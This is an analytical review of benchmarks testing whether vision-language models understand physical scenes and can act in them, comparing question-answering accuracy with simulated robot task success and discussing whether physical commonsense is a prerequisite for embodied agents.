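| Model | Deciding person, no help | Both scenes fully correct, no help | Deciding person, calculation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 34% | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 34% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 34% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 24% | 85% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 69% | 27% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 13% | 91% |

Without help, the best models do clearly better than chance but are far from reliable. Misreading the picture seems to explain few of their errors. When Ferrara replaced the picture with exact coordinates in text, the unaided accuracy of three Claude models changed by at most six points. Telling the models which step decides the answer also helped little in most cases. Ferrara concludes that the models fail at the quantitative step, because they can use the deciding number when they have it but don't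 find it on their own.

That conclusion is plausible, but the final hint includes speeds and other quantities that no still image can show. Some of the improvement must come from this extra information, and the experiment can't separate that from the benefit of seeing the calculation laid out. Ferrara also didn't test people, who might struggle when the outcome depends on a quarter of a grid square.

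### What these tests can miss

A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture without seeing it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested this by removing the images from a set of spatial tasks, and some scores barely changed. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without any images, so a perfect score on that task is not evidence that a model can use visual information.

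The remedy is to also run every test without visual input. PAI-Bench passes this check, since models did no better than guessing when Zhou and colleagues gave them no video frames. On Causal-Plan-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 36.99 to 20.07 without visual information, and every model tested this way scored close to 25% on the multiple-choice half. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that individual questions may still contain giveaways, but guessing from the text can't account for the overall scores.

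A different problem with multiple-choice questions is that a model can pick the right option through bad reasoning. *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?* (Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues, 2025) shows two models that both correctly picked "withdraw bolt" as the action in a video after reasoning in very different ways. The options also make the task easier, because they include the correct action in a short list that a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have.

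Paired questions make lucky answers rarer. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes MVP, a benchmark that pairs similar videos with the same question but opposite answers and requires a model to get both right. Pairing can lower scores a lot. On the full DominoBench set, GPT-6 Astra correctly predicted what would happen to everyone in 60% of single scenes, but in both scenes of only 39% of pairs. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) includes a stricter benchmark, *VisPhyWorld*, in which the model has to rebuild the scene as simulator code that researchers can run.

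Pairs can also reveal that a model isn't using the evidence, which a test that scores only final answers could miss. In *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026), a model is shown an image of one experiment's result, such as how far a block slid, and must either answer a question about a new trial or choose the cheapest further experiment that would settle it. The two images in each pair show different measurements, chosen so that the correct choice differs too. When answering directly, six open models made the same choice for both images in at least 95% of pairs. Brief reasoning made them change their choice more often, but the best model still got both choices right in only 5.9% of pairs.

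For robots, the most important weakness of these tests is that many questions don't need a precise answer. A model can correctly predict that a plate will fit into a rack even if it can't give the angle, but a robot loading a dishwasher needs the angle because it has only about a centimetre to spare. Peng and colleagues separate questions about which event will occur from questions about how far, how much or exactly where. Current models answer about 80% of their questions about spatial relations correctly but only 35% of those about relative size, which suggests that the second kind is much harder. A benchmark made up mostly of the first kind would make models look better than they are. Even exact answers don't show whether a model can produce the right movement, which needs a different kind of test.

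Question-answering tests can also make models look worse than they are. Most models in PAI-Bench saw only 16 frames of each video, and DominoBench reduces a moving scene to a single still image. Answer keys also contain mistakes. When two other language models reviewed the 410 TriPhysBench answers, at least one objected to 18 of them. A robot can also nudge an object and see what happens, which none of these tests allows.

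That option is useful only if the model can tell when it is unsure. Ferrara asked the models how likely each person was to be hit. Without help, the four Claude models that completed the full set (not including Fable 5.2) gave the deciding person a probability of at least 80% or at most 20% in roughly two-thirds of the scenes. Those confident predictions were right only 59 to 63% of the time. A robot that relied on such estimates would often go ahead when it should have checked first.

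## Does a right answer about a scene lead to a right action in it?

Not reliably. When researchers test both in the same attempt, models that answer correctly act somewhat better, but most of their attempts still fail.

Earlier models also showed a gap between describing a scene correctly and acting correctly in it. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, first posted in August 2025) tested 17 vision-language models on six physics games, including pool and PHYRE, a set of puzzles in which the player places a ball to set off the right collision. In most of the games, the benchmark made seeing easier by labelling the objects or simplifying the picture, and made aiming easier by reducing the possible moves to a short menu. Most models still did no better than a program that moved at random. On PHYRE, the random program solved 7.6% of the puzzles within ten attempts, Claude Opus 4 solved 7.2%, and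 OpenAI's o3, the best model, solved 23.1%. Some models correctly described what had to happen and then chose a move that didn't make it happen. A high score could also be misleading, since GPT-4o-mini succeeded at pool every time by repeating the same full-power shot straight at the target ball in a simulation with no randomness.

### How WorldLeague scores an attempt

WorldLeague, 60 simulated robot tasks by Zhou and colleagues, allows a more direct comparison, because each vision-language model first acts in a scene and then answers questions about the same attempt. The benchmark appeared in November 2026 with results for 13 systems. Eight are vision-language models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They steer a mobile two-armed robot by choosing commands such as "move the base 40 cm to the right" or "raise the arm 8 cm". A controller carries out each command, and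 the model then receives new images and a message about whether the motion finished or why it stopped. The other five systems, three VLAs and two WAMs, use their own controls and don't answer questions.

The models receive the questions in the initial instruction but answer them only after the physical result in the simulator is final. They can use the first overview of the scene, the final images and their notes to answer. Of the 73 questions, 32 are about the scene at the start, 27 about the final state and 14 about what happened in between.

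Each attempt gets two physical scores. A task has m goal items, and the evaluator gives each one a progress value p between 0 and 1. The Interactive Score is the average of these values on a scale of 100:

I = (100 / m) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)

Physical success is stricter. Each bracket below equals 1 if the goal item G or the constraint C holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure makes the whole product zero:

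S = [G₁] × … × [Gₘ] × [C₁] × … × [Cₖ]

In task T38, the robot inspects nine food items before it learns which of them to deliver. The task has four goal items: finishing the survey, reaching the point when the request arrives, selecting the requested objects, and delivering all of them. Sol and Astra met only the first two. They delivered nothing, but each got an Interactive Score of (100 / 4) × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 50. Their physical success was 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 = 0. Fable met all four and completed the task. On another task, Kimi K3.1 Pro earned the full 100 points but failed because it broke a constraint.

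### What the systems achieved

Fable had the highest average Interactive Score, 28.58 out of 100, and achieved 13 of the 60 goals. Sol scored 22.28 and Astra 20.06. None of the five robot-trained policies achieved more than three goals. The table shows the number of goals achieved, grouped by the main difficulty of the task.

| Main difficulty | Tasks | Fable | Sol | Astra | Any of the 13 systems |
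|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Finding the intended object | 17 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Geometry | 17 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Physics | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rules and disturbances | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 60 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 17 |

One of the geometry goals was to have an object in a container, and the object was already inside at the start. All eight vision-language models passed by leaving it there.

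Sol completed one of the seven physics tasks, and no system scored any points on the other six. Three of these tasks require the robot to run controlled trials with several objects, choose one based on the results and deliver it by ramp. In 24 attempts at these three tasks, the vision-language models never completed a trial, so they never had the evidence they needed to choose. Their zeros there are therefore weak evidence that they lack the physical commonsense to choose well.

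Some of the partial credit is also too easy to earn. In three tasks with mirrors, every vision-language model got credit for having the selected object at its destination, even Qwen3.8-27B, which failed to produce a valid command in 70% of its decisions. In one task with a tray, all eight models got credit for keeping objects the right distance apart, although none of them put anything on the tray. These conditions probably hold, or nearly hold, before the robot moves. These four tasks and the container task account for 40 of the 114 attempts in which a vision-language model earned any points. They also account for 3.9 of the 4.6 points earned by Jev-1.14.0, the lowest-scoring vision-language model.

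### What the 71.8% means

In WorldLeague, the vision-language models answered every question correctly in 347 of their 480 attempts, but 249 of those 347 (71.8%) earned an Interactive Score of zero. Zeros were common whatever the models answered. Of the 133 attempts with at least one wrong answer, 117 (88%) scored zero, bringing the total to 366 of 480 (76.3%).

| | Attempts | Zero points | Full points |
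|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer right | 347 | 249 (72%) | 38 (11%) |
| At least one answer wrong | 133 | 117 (88%) | 4 (3%) |

Models made some progress in 28% of the attempts in which they answered every question correctly, and in 12% of the others. But answering every question correctly was a poor predictor of whether a model would make any progress in a particular attempt. The correlation between the two is about 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

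Little of this relation seems to come from stronger models both answering and acting better. When each model is compared only with itself, seven of the eight score zero less often after right answers, and the average difference is 14 percentage points, compared with 16 in the pooled figures. Fable scored zero 51% of the time when all its answers were right and 76% otherwise, while Jev showed practically no difference. The best model at answering was not the best at acting. Sol had the highest average score on the questions, 84%, while Fable came fourth with 74%.

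Task difficulty is harder to rule out. A simple scene may be easier both to describe and to act in, and nearly all the models tried each task only once, so the results can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of understanding the scene. Difficulty certainly affects the 71.8% figure, because 216 of the 366 zeros come from 27 tasks on which none of the 13 systems earned any points. A model could understand one of those scenes perfectly and still fail because the task is beyond current systems.

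A failed attempt can also make some questions easy, so a correct answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model knew how to do the task. One physics task ends with a question about which object completed a valid trial. Sol had completed no trials and correctly answered "none". Qwen scored 96% on the questions about the final state, the highest of any model, but its Interactive Score on the same tasks was only 5.

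A better test is to question the model before the robot moves. Zhou and colleagues asked Sol one question about the initial scene in each of 12 tasks and kept the answer out of the information Sol used to act. Sol answered six questions correctly. It completed three of those tasks and scored zero on the other three. It also completed two of the six tasks whose question it answered wrongly. Twelve tasks are too few to distinguish three successes out of six from two out of six, but this design comes closest to testing whether understanding a scene helps a model act in it.

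### A standing tower and a wrong answer

A right action can also be followed by a wrong answer. In task T21, the robot has to collect a chopping board and two boxes from different counters and stack them in a stable order. Sol put the board at the bottom, a cookie box in the middle and a shoe box on top. After it let go, the stack stood still throughout the one-second check. Sol then answered wrongly when asked which order would be the most stable.

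The two results are compatible because the question was about the best order, while any order that worked was enough for the task. Luck probably also played a part, because Sol failed to build the tower in its three other runs with the same kind of commands. In one of those, it needed 12 grasp attempts to pick up the cookie box and ran out of decisions before moving the shoe box.

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) notes that success at a task depends on perception, knowledge, control and the environment together, so two systems can have the same success rate for different reasons. A system can succeed through a well-practised movement despite lacking the relevant knowledge, or fail through poor control despite having it. Building one tower successfully is therefore weak evidence of physical understanding, just as one correct answer is weak evidence of physical skill.

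### Why answering and acting come apart

A model can answer correctly without moving the robot, often by getting a single fact right. Whether it acts successfully depends on where the robot is standing, what its arms can reach, and whether every step goes well enough until the object comes to rest. The WorldLeague records contain failures at several of these points.

Many attempts failed because the robot was in the wrong place. In the small experiment mentioned earlier, ready-made skills took over the fine arm movements, but Sol still had trouble positioning the robot. All 52 of its grasp attempts with these skills failed. The object was out of reach in 30 of them, the arm stopped before it could grasp the object in 19, two were cancelled, and one failed an orientation check. Sol completed none of the experiment's three tasks with the skills, and one without them, using only basic motion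 commands.

Even pointing at the right spot in a scene is different from answering a question about it. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) tested two sizes of the open model Molmo2 on both tasks, and one was better at answering questions about the scene while the other was better at marking the target in the image.

Other attempts failed near the end, when the robot had to leave an object in the right arrangement. In the three mirror tasks, Fable was the only vision-language model to place an object stably in the requested position relative to another, and it did so once. In five tray tasks, the models got the target objects onto the tray in 3 of 40 attempts and never left them in a stable arrangement. A correct answer about where an object belongs only has to name the place, but in the mirror tasks the simulator also requires the object to stay almost motionless for half a second, and one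 of these tasks requires a minimum distance from a second object.

Models also failed to use what they had seen earlier. In five delivery tasks, the robot has to compare a scene before and after a change, pick out the object that changed, and take it to the destination that goes with that change. The models completed the comparison in 8 of 40 attempts. Only one of those eight attempts, again by Fable, ended with the right object in the right place. Similarly, in T38, Sol and Astra surveyed the food but didn't deliver what the request named.

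Stopping too early was mainly a problem for the weaker models. Gemini-Decision-1 and Jev typically used less than a fifth of their allowed decisions before wrongly declaring a task finished. By contrast, Sol and Astra each ran out of decisions in 43 of 60 attempts, and none of those attempts succeeded.

Success depended more on whether the model chose motions that brought the robot closer to the goal, and changed its approach when something went wrong, than on whether the controller completed the motions. The controller completed 95% of the motions that Jev ordered, but Jev's only success was the object that was already in its container. It completed only 71% of Sol's motions, often failing because the arm was blocked, but Sol achieved nine goals.

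Sol answered the question about the scene correctly in two runs, but the physical results differed. When it received messages about why motions had stopped, it placed an object correctly and declared the task finished at its 41st decision. Without those messages, it reached the limit of 52 decisions with the placement still unconfirmed. There was only one run in each condition, so we can't tell how often this happens.

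### Sitting down on nothing

Knowing where one's own body is poses a separate problem. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine vision-language models control of a simulated human body in 41 furnished houses. About every half second of movement, the model receives a view from the body's position and chooses one of eight skills, such as walking, turning or sitting, along with a distance, angle or height. Another network turns the choice into a natural movement. Walls block the body and its arms can knock things over, but it never loses its balance. Failures therefore usually come from bad choices rather than clumsy movement.

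Some attempts required the model to find a bed, couch or toilet, walk its body up to it and sit down. Others ended once the body reached an object such as a plant. The best model, Gemini 3.1, found its target in 65% of attempts and stopped within 20 cm of it in 42%. When the task required sitting, Gemini completed all of it in only 17% of attempts, compared with 3.4% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude 4.8. The target appeared clearly in Gemini's view in 70% of attempts, and Gemini reported it as visible in nearly all of those, so recognition was not the main obstacle.

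Across the nine models, the body reached the seat in 726 attempts, but 513 of these failed. In 58% of the failures, the model issued the sit command when there was nothing under the body to sit on. In another 14%, the body sat on the wrong object or on the floor, and in 9% it reached the seat and then moved off. In the remaining 19%, the model never issued the sit command.

The models made similar mistakes while walking. In 30% of the attempts where a model had seen the target but failed to reach it and stop, the model stopped too far away and declared that it had arrived. In 20%, the body was already close enough, but the model kept going. In 14%, the body was stuck against an obstacle while the model kept commanding it to move forward.

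Siyao and colleagues call the missing ability "embodied self-awareness". Their models had an unusual handicap, though, because they received only camera images and a written history, with no sense of touch or readings of the body's posture. A person who backs up to a couch feels its edge against their legs, while these models had to remember where the couch was after turning away from it. Siyao and colleagues acknowledge that the missing signals could partly explain why the models lacked this ability. The models they tested are also older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

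An experiment by Siyao and colleagues shows that answers can help a model act. Before the body carries out certain skills, the harness runs a short check using only the current view, such as whether the path ahead is clear or whether the body is right up against the seat before it turns to sit. If the answer is no, the harness replaces the planned movement. When the researchers removed these checks in a test with the open model Gemma 4 31B on 100 attempts, the share that reached the target and stopped fell from 27% to 2%, and the share that sat down successfully fell from 19% to zero. The share that found the target fell only from 58% to 51%.

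A correct answer can improve an action if it concerns the next movement and arrives in time to change that movement. Siyao and colleagues introduced the checks because the models' spatial judgments got worse as the history of an attempt grew. Most question-answering tests measure only judgments about one image. A model might judge a distance correctly in such a test and still misjudge it in the middle of a long task.

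### Where the losses occur

*IMBench* (Maurya, Jain et al., 2026) tested understanding, planning and execution separately on tasks for a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm has to slide a flat plate to the table's edge, as in the humanoid trials. Human graders judged whether a model had identified the physical obstacle and whether its plan would overcome it. GPT-5.5 averaged 74% on understanding and 70% on planning, but succeeded in only 11% of attempts when it controlled the arm. Because execution was tested on only 16 of the 35 tasks, these figures don't give the exact loss at each stage, but the largest drop clearly came between planning and execution.

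GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on only three of the 16 tasks. It did best at knocking over dominoes, where a slightly misplaced push still works. When Maurya and colleagues gave it the exact positions of the objects, its average success rose only to 19%, so better perception would not have fixed most of the failures. Success stayed at zero on tasks that required precise alignment, timing or balance.

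Planning can be the weak point too. On a task of catching a sliding object, the models scored between 88% and 95% on understanding what made it difficult. Most of them then failed completely at planning because they left out the steps for tracking the object and timing the catch.

The gap is much smaller when the model can use ready-made skills for physical movement. In *ROAM-Bench* (2026), Ran, Mo and colleagues tested models on 250 tasks in simulated buildings, such as counting all the mugs in a home. The model chooses where to go and what to open or pick up, and the simulator performs the movement. All but 30 of the tasks require the model to give an answer at the end rather than move an object. GPT-6 Astra reached the right result in 73.2% of the tasks, and in 69.2% it had also made the required observations and actions. People scored 84% on both measures in a sample of 100 tasks.

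Astra's scores on ROAM-Bench and WorldLeague suggest that it can search a building and report what is there much more reliably than it can rearrange objects through basic motion commands, though the scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ in more than the amount of physical work. Six of the seven models did worse at moving an object to a new place than at any of the other four groups of tasks, even with ready-made skills. The most common early mistake was picking up the wrong object.

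ROAM-Bench also shows why a correct answer can be weak evidence that a model has inspected a scene. The older GPT-5.6-Sol got the right result in 34.4% of tasks, but it also made the required observations and actions in only 19.2% of tasks. Across all seven models, more than half of the correct results that lacked these steps came from one type of task, in which the robot's position readings already supplied the information needed for the answer. Those cases are harmless, but others are harder to excuse, such as when a model correctly reported six mirrors after seeing only five.

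*Answering Without Arriving* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an agent built on a small open model had to travel to targets in a simulated environment and answer questions. It reached none of its targets in 200 attempts and moved about a metre on average, but 45.5% of its answers were correct. All its commands were valid too, so someone who checked only the answers and the validity of the commands could easily have missed that it never arrived.

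### What WorldLeague leaves out

All the WorldLeague tasks take place in simulation, and nearly every system tried each one only once. Sol ran the full set a second time with different random settings. Its Interactive Score changed on 11 of the 60 tasks, but its average only fell from 22.28 to 21.44. The overall averages may therefore be fairly stable, but the scores for a single kind of difficulty are not. Sol's physics score fell from 14.29 to zero because it didn't build the tower the second time, and its memory score rose from 27 to 42. Fable's lead in navigation is also uncertain, because its advantage in completed goals comes from one task out of five.

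WorldLeague also requires the models to choose one command at a time from a fixed list, and they can't write a program to control the robot. They get no demonstrations or practice attempts. The strongest models ran at medium reasoning effort, and the simulated world kept moving while they computed. Some tests with fewer of these restrictions, including the GPT-6 Astra study described earlier, report much higher success rates, though on different tasks.

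These restrictions affect the physical scores much more than the answers, because the models answer at the end, when nothing more can go wrong in the scene. Part of the gap between answering and acting therefore comes from the test conditions, and a better harness could narrow it even if the models' knowledge of physics stayed the same.

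## Is physical commonsense a prerequisite for such agents?

Many researchers who build tests of physical understanding assume that such agents need physical commonsense. According to NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), which introduced two models trained to reason about video, systems that act in the physical world "need first to perceive, understand, and reason about" it. In PAI-Bench, Zhou and colleagues list physical common sense as one of two capabilities that robust models "must possess". Xu and colleagues, who built the DeepPHY physics games, call physical reasoning the "cornerstone" of embodied intelligence.

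These endorsements aren't fully independent. PAI-Bench and *Cosmos-Reason1* both describe 604 commonsense questions about 426 videos, in nearly identical categories. All three papers also use the claim to motivate their work and don't test it. None of them sets out the whole argument, but it seems to run like this:

1. A generalist will meet tasks for which it has no stored routine.
2. To succeed at such a task, it has to foresee what its possible actions would do.
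3. Foreseeing what actions do to objects, materials and bodies is physical commonsense.
4. So a generalist must have physical commonsense first.

A robot that has only loaded plates into a dishwasher has no stored movement that fits a wine glass. To load one, it has to predict, without trying either, that the glass would topple between the plate prongs and that a grip suited to a plate could snap the stem.

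The first premise is probably true, although a routine for plates may also work for bowls, so a large enough set of routines could cover many tasks that look new. The second depends on how much damage mistakes do. A robot can safely find out by trying whether a sponge fits in a cup, but testing how hard it can squeeze the stem of a glass could break the glass. The third may be too strong, because knowing what one gripper will do to one object over the next half second is much narrower than everyday knowledge of what falls, spills and breaks.

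The bigger problem with the conclusion is the word "first". The premises are about what an agent must have when it acts, not the order in which it learns things. For example, a swimmer needs breath control to swim well but learns most of it by swimming.

*Cosmos-Reason1* gives a separate reason for starting with commonsense. Training robots in the real world is expensive and risky, and a system that already has commonsense could learn new skills with little trial and error. If that is right, commonsense is a cheaper and safer place to start, but not necessarily a prerequisite.

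### What the claim could mean

"Physical commonsense" can refer to at least three things in an agent:

- Stated knowledge: the agent can say that the glass will topple.
- Implicit prediction: the agent's network carries information about what will happen, and its movements depend on that information, even if it can't put any of it into words.
- Practical skill: the agent handles the glass in a way that suits the physics, whatever goes on inside it.

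People can have a physical skill without explicitly knowing how they do it. To turn right, a cyclist first steers slightly to the left, which tips the bicycle into the turn. Many experienced cyclists don't know that they do this, though they presumably have some implicit prediction of how the bicycle will lean.

If physical commonsense just means practical skill, it is trivially a prerequisite, because an agent that handles unfamiliar objects well must have the skill to do so. The disagreement is therefore about whether such agents need stated knowledge or implicit prediction.

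"Prerequisite" is also ambiguous. An agent might need physical commonsense before it can learn to act, need it to act well, or acquire it by learning to act. The last two are compatible, since an agent can acquire commonsense through practice and then rely on it to act skillfully. The table shows what kind of finding would count against each of the main combinations.

| Claim | What would count against it |
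|---|---|
| Stated knowledge has to come before skilled action | An agent that succeeds at unfamiliar tasks but can't answer questions about them |
| Implicit prediction has to be a part of the agent | An agent that succeeds at unfamiliar tasks without any usable information about what its actions will do |
| Only learning to act produces physical commonsense | A model that acts well in unfamiliar situations after learning only from text, images and video |

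The papers that call physical common sense a prerequisite are inconsistent about whether it comes before acting. Zhou and colleagues write in their introduction that "we learned to think because we had to move, grasp, and survive", which puts acting first. A few pages later, they write that people acquire physical common sense mainly through passive observation. *Cosmos-Reason1* also favours observation. It treats common sense as independent of any particular body and leaves learning from interaction to future work.

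The infant experiments described earlier give this view some support, because five-month-olds have expectations about solid objects when they can barely handle any. But watching may not be enough to learn how to act. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movement carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws to meet an approaching surface and avoided an apparent drop. The kittens that had ridden did neither until they had spent some time moving around freely. The experiment concerns the link between vision and movement rather than knowledge of objects, but a robot needs both.

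### The case for acting first

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against the second premise. He claimed that detailed internal models of the world get in the way of simple intelligent behaviour, and that a robot does better to "use the world as its own model", for example by looking again to see where an obstacle is instead of predicting where it will be.

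Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory at MIT, worked on this principle. It wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans. Its arm searched until a can broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and a reflex then closed the hand. Herbert had no central model of the office and no stored prediction of what a can would do. It coped with cluttered rooms that nobody had prepared for it, which many robots with elaborate internal models couldn't do at the time.

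Looking again works well when mistakes do little harm and the robot can look often. It doesn't help with the stem of the wine glass, because the glass has already broken by the time the sensors register the damage. Herbert also had only one job, and its designers had decided in advance that a light grip would hold an empty can. Herbert is good evidence that competent action doesn't need stated knowledge, but much weaker evidence that an agent can do without such knowledge when it has to pursue goals its designers never considered.

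In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that animals have been evolving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult because people aren't very good at it. If so, the human ability to state physical facts is a small addition built on much older abilities, and a model could learn to state the facts without having those abilities.

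Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes robot models trained on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. Small models stopped improving as the data grew, while larger ones continued to improve. The post links this to Moravec's paradox and suggests that physical commonsense "may have a higher activation threshold in terms of compute". On this view, a model gains physical commonsense by training on enough physical interaction, and cannot get it beforehand from any number of captioned images.

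The company's measurements don't test that interpretation. They cover how accurately the models predict the next recorded movement and how often real robots complete tasks. Both could improve whether the models learned physics or more routines. The post also describes an architecture that builds on vision and language models, so GEN-0 isn't a clear example of learning from interaction alone.

### Do better answers make a better policy?

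If stated knowledge has to come first, a VLM that answers questions better should make a better starting point for a robot policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM4VLA*. They turned nine open VLMs into VLAs in the same way, adding less than 1% new parameters to each. They then trained all nine on the same robot data and tested them in three simulated environments. Calvin gives the robot sequences of five tasks in a scene whose colours and layout it hasn't seen, and the score is the average number completed per sequence. SimplerEnv has four pick-and-place tasks, and Libero-10 has ten longer tasks. The table gives the results for five of the models.

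| Starting VLM | Parameters of the VLA | Calvin, out of 5 | SimplerEnv | Libero-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Across all nine models, the correlation between question-answering ability and robot performance was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero-10. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv.

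With only nine models, both negative correlations are compatible with anything from a strong negative relation to a moderate positive one. The Calvin result also needs caution. Kosmos-2 and the two PaliGemma models hadn't taken most of the question-answering tests, so Zhang and colleagues estimated their ability from narrower tests and marked the scores down. Much of the Calvin correlation comes from the gap between those three models and the six Qwen models. Among the Qwen models, the smallest had the best Calvin score.

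A second experiment avoids the problem of comparing different families of models. Zhang and colleagues compared a policy built from one VLM with policies built from versions of it that had extra training on embodied tasks. One dataset had 667,000 questions about robot recordings, including whether an attempt had succeeded and which way the robot would move next. Training on it raised the model's score on that dataset's own test by 60%, but the policy's Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 3.76. None of the seven kinds of extra training raised the Calvin score. The drops ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 tasks, which is too small to show that the training did harm, but there is no sign of the benefit we would expect if physical commonsense were a prerequisite.

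Yet the policies did benefit from the VLMs' training. When Zhang and colleagues started a seven-billion-parameter model from random weights instead of a trained VLM, its Calvin score fell from 4.06 to 1.77 and its SimplerEnv success rate from 47% to 18%. Training on images and text evidently gives the policies something useful that question-answering scores measure badly. This may include implicit predictions about objects, but it could also be the ability to recognize a carrot and understand the word "carrot", which involves no physics.

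The vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers for the rest of the network, mattered most. Keeping it fixed during robot training cut the same model's Calvin score to 2.82, while keeping the word representations fixed cut it only to 3.87. Zhang and colleagues then trained a smaller VLM to predict a robot's movements from real camera images before building the policy. With the encoder fixed from then on, success on SimplerEnv was 46% if the encoder had been updated during this earlier training and 28% if it hadn't. They conclude that the features suited to describing a scene differ from those a robot needs to move in it, and that control data supplies what is missing.

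This is some evidence that a model can acquire part of what it needs to act by learning to act. The evidence would be stronger if the movements in the earlier training had not come from the same collection of robot recordings that the policy later trained on. When the encoder was also trained during the later stage, the advantage shrank to three percentage points, or three attempts out of 96.

All these tests are also limited because Zhang and colleagues tested the policies on kinds of task the policies had already practised, with at most a new scene or a change from real images to simulated ones. *VLM4VLA* is good evidence that stated knowledge adds little when a robot has demonstrations to learn from, but it leaves open the harder case in the first premise, where the robot has no stored routine for the task.

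### Teaching a model to reason before it acts

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *Embodied-R1.5*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter VLM on a large dataset covering space, planning, correcting mistakes and pointing to places in an image. They then attached a small network that produces movements and fine-tuned the whole system on each benchmark's robot data, without the large-scale training on robot movements that most VLAs receive. The system outscored π0.5, the successor to π0, by 92.4% to 72.7% on one set of SimplerEnv tasks and by 97.3% to 96.9% on LIBERO.

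Yuan and colleagues conclude that embodied reasoning can "partially substitute" for large-scale training on robot movements. But π0.5 differs from their model in many ways, including the VLM it started from. They ran a better comparison on LIBERO, between their model and Qwen3-VL-8B, the VLM they built it from, with the same action network attached to both. After 10,000 training steps, the reasoning-trained model succeeded in 92% of attempts and Qwen3-VL-8B in 82%. After 80,000 steps, the figures were 97% and 96%.

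So the extra training made learning much faster and the final policy slightly better. The plain VLM almost matched π0.5 without it, so the choice of VLM and training set-up accounts for most of the LIBERO result. But a score of 96% leaves little room for improvement, and Yuan and colleagues don't give the plain model's score on the SimplerEnv tasks where they beat π0.5 by 20 points.

The training data also makes it hard to tell what kind of commonsense helped. Its roughly 400,000 pointing examples include paths that a gripper or an object should follow, many of them extracted from recordings of robots at work. Learning to draw a gripper's path across an image is close to learning a movement, and very different from learning to answer whether a cup will spill.

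The pointing results better support the view that stated knowledge can guide action. On seven simulated tasks, the model only marked points in the image, and a fixed program turned them into movements. With no training on these tasks, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 73% for a version of π0.5 that had seen 400 demonstrations of each. It did best at pressing a bell, which mainly requires finding the right spot, succeeding 99% of the time to π0.5's 66%. At placing a shoe, it succeeded 50% of the time to π0.5's 93%. On a real robot, it picked up tools by the handle in all six attempts, while two other models did so in two of six. It opened a cabinet door, which requires pulling along an arc, in only one of six attempts.

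Knowing where to touch an object therefore helps a lot when the movement is simple, but much less when success depends on how the object and the hand move together.

### The pot and its handles

RoboColiseum is a simulated test platform for robots. In October 2026, its developers published results for four general-purpose models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and two from OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. One task requires two arms to lift a cooking pot. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report on the results, describes a model that recognized the pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the testers added an instruction to grasp the handles, the model lifted the pot steadily with both arms.

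The model probably had the knowledge and skill to lift the pot by its handles but didn't use that knowledge when it chose where to grip. The news report takes the failure as proof that large models lack physical commonsense, but models like this one were trained on countless descriptions of people lifting pots, and any of them could almost certainly explain what the handles are for. Once the instruction mentioned the handles, the model found them and moved both arms correctly, so neither perception nor control was the main obstacle.

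This is only one example. The news report leaves out which model it was and how many times the testers tried each version, and nobody seems to have asked the model beforehand how to lift a pot. In *RoboColiseum*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores across 22 combinations of robot and task, but that supports the platform's overall scores, not any interpretation of a single attempt.

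The same tests also show the limits of this kind of help. GPT-6 Astra failed to pick up a bowl with a multi-fingered hand, even after the testers gave it the geometry of the fingers and palm. When they left out the description of an ordinary gripper's shape and how it makes contact, the robot kept trying different hand positions. These results weaken the case for commonsense that doesn't depend on a body. "Lift a pot by its handles" holds for most bodies, but the right way to grip the handles depends on the hand.

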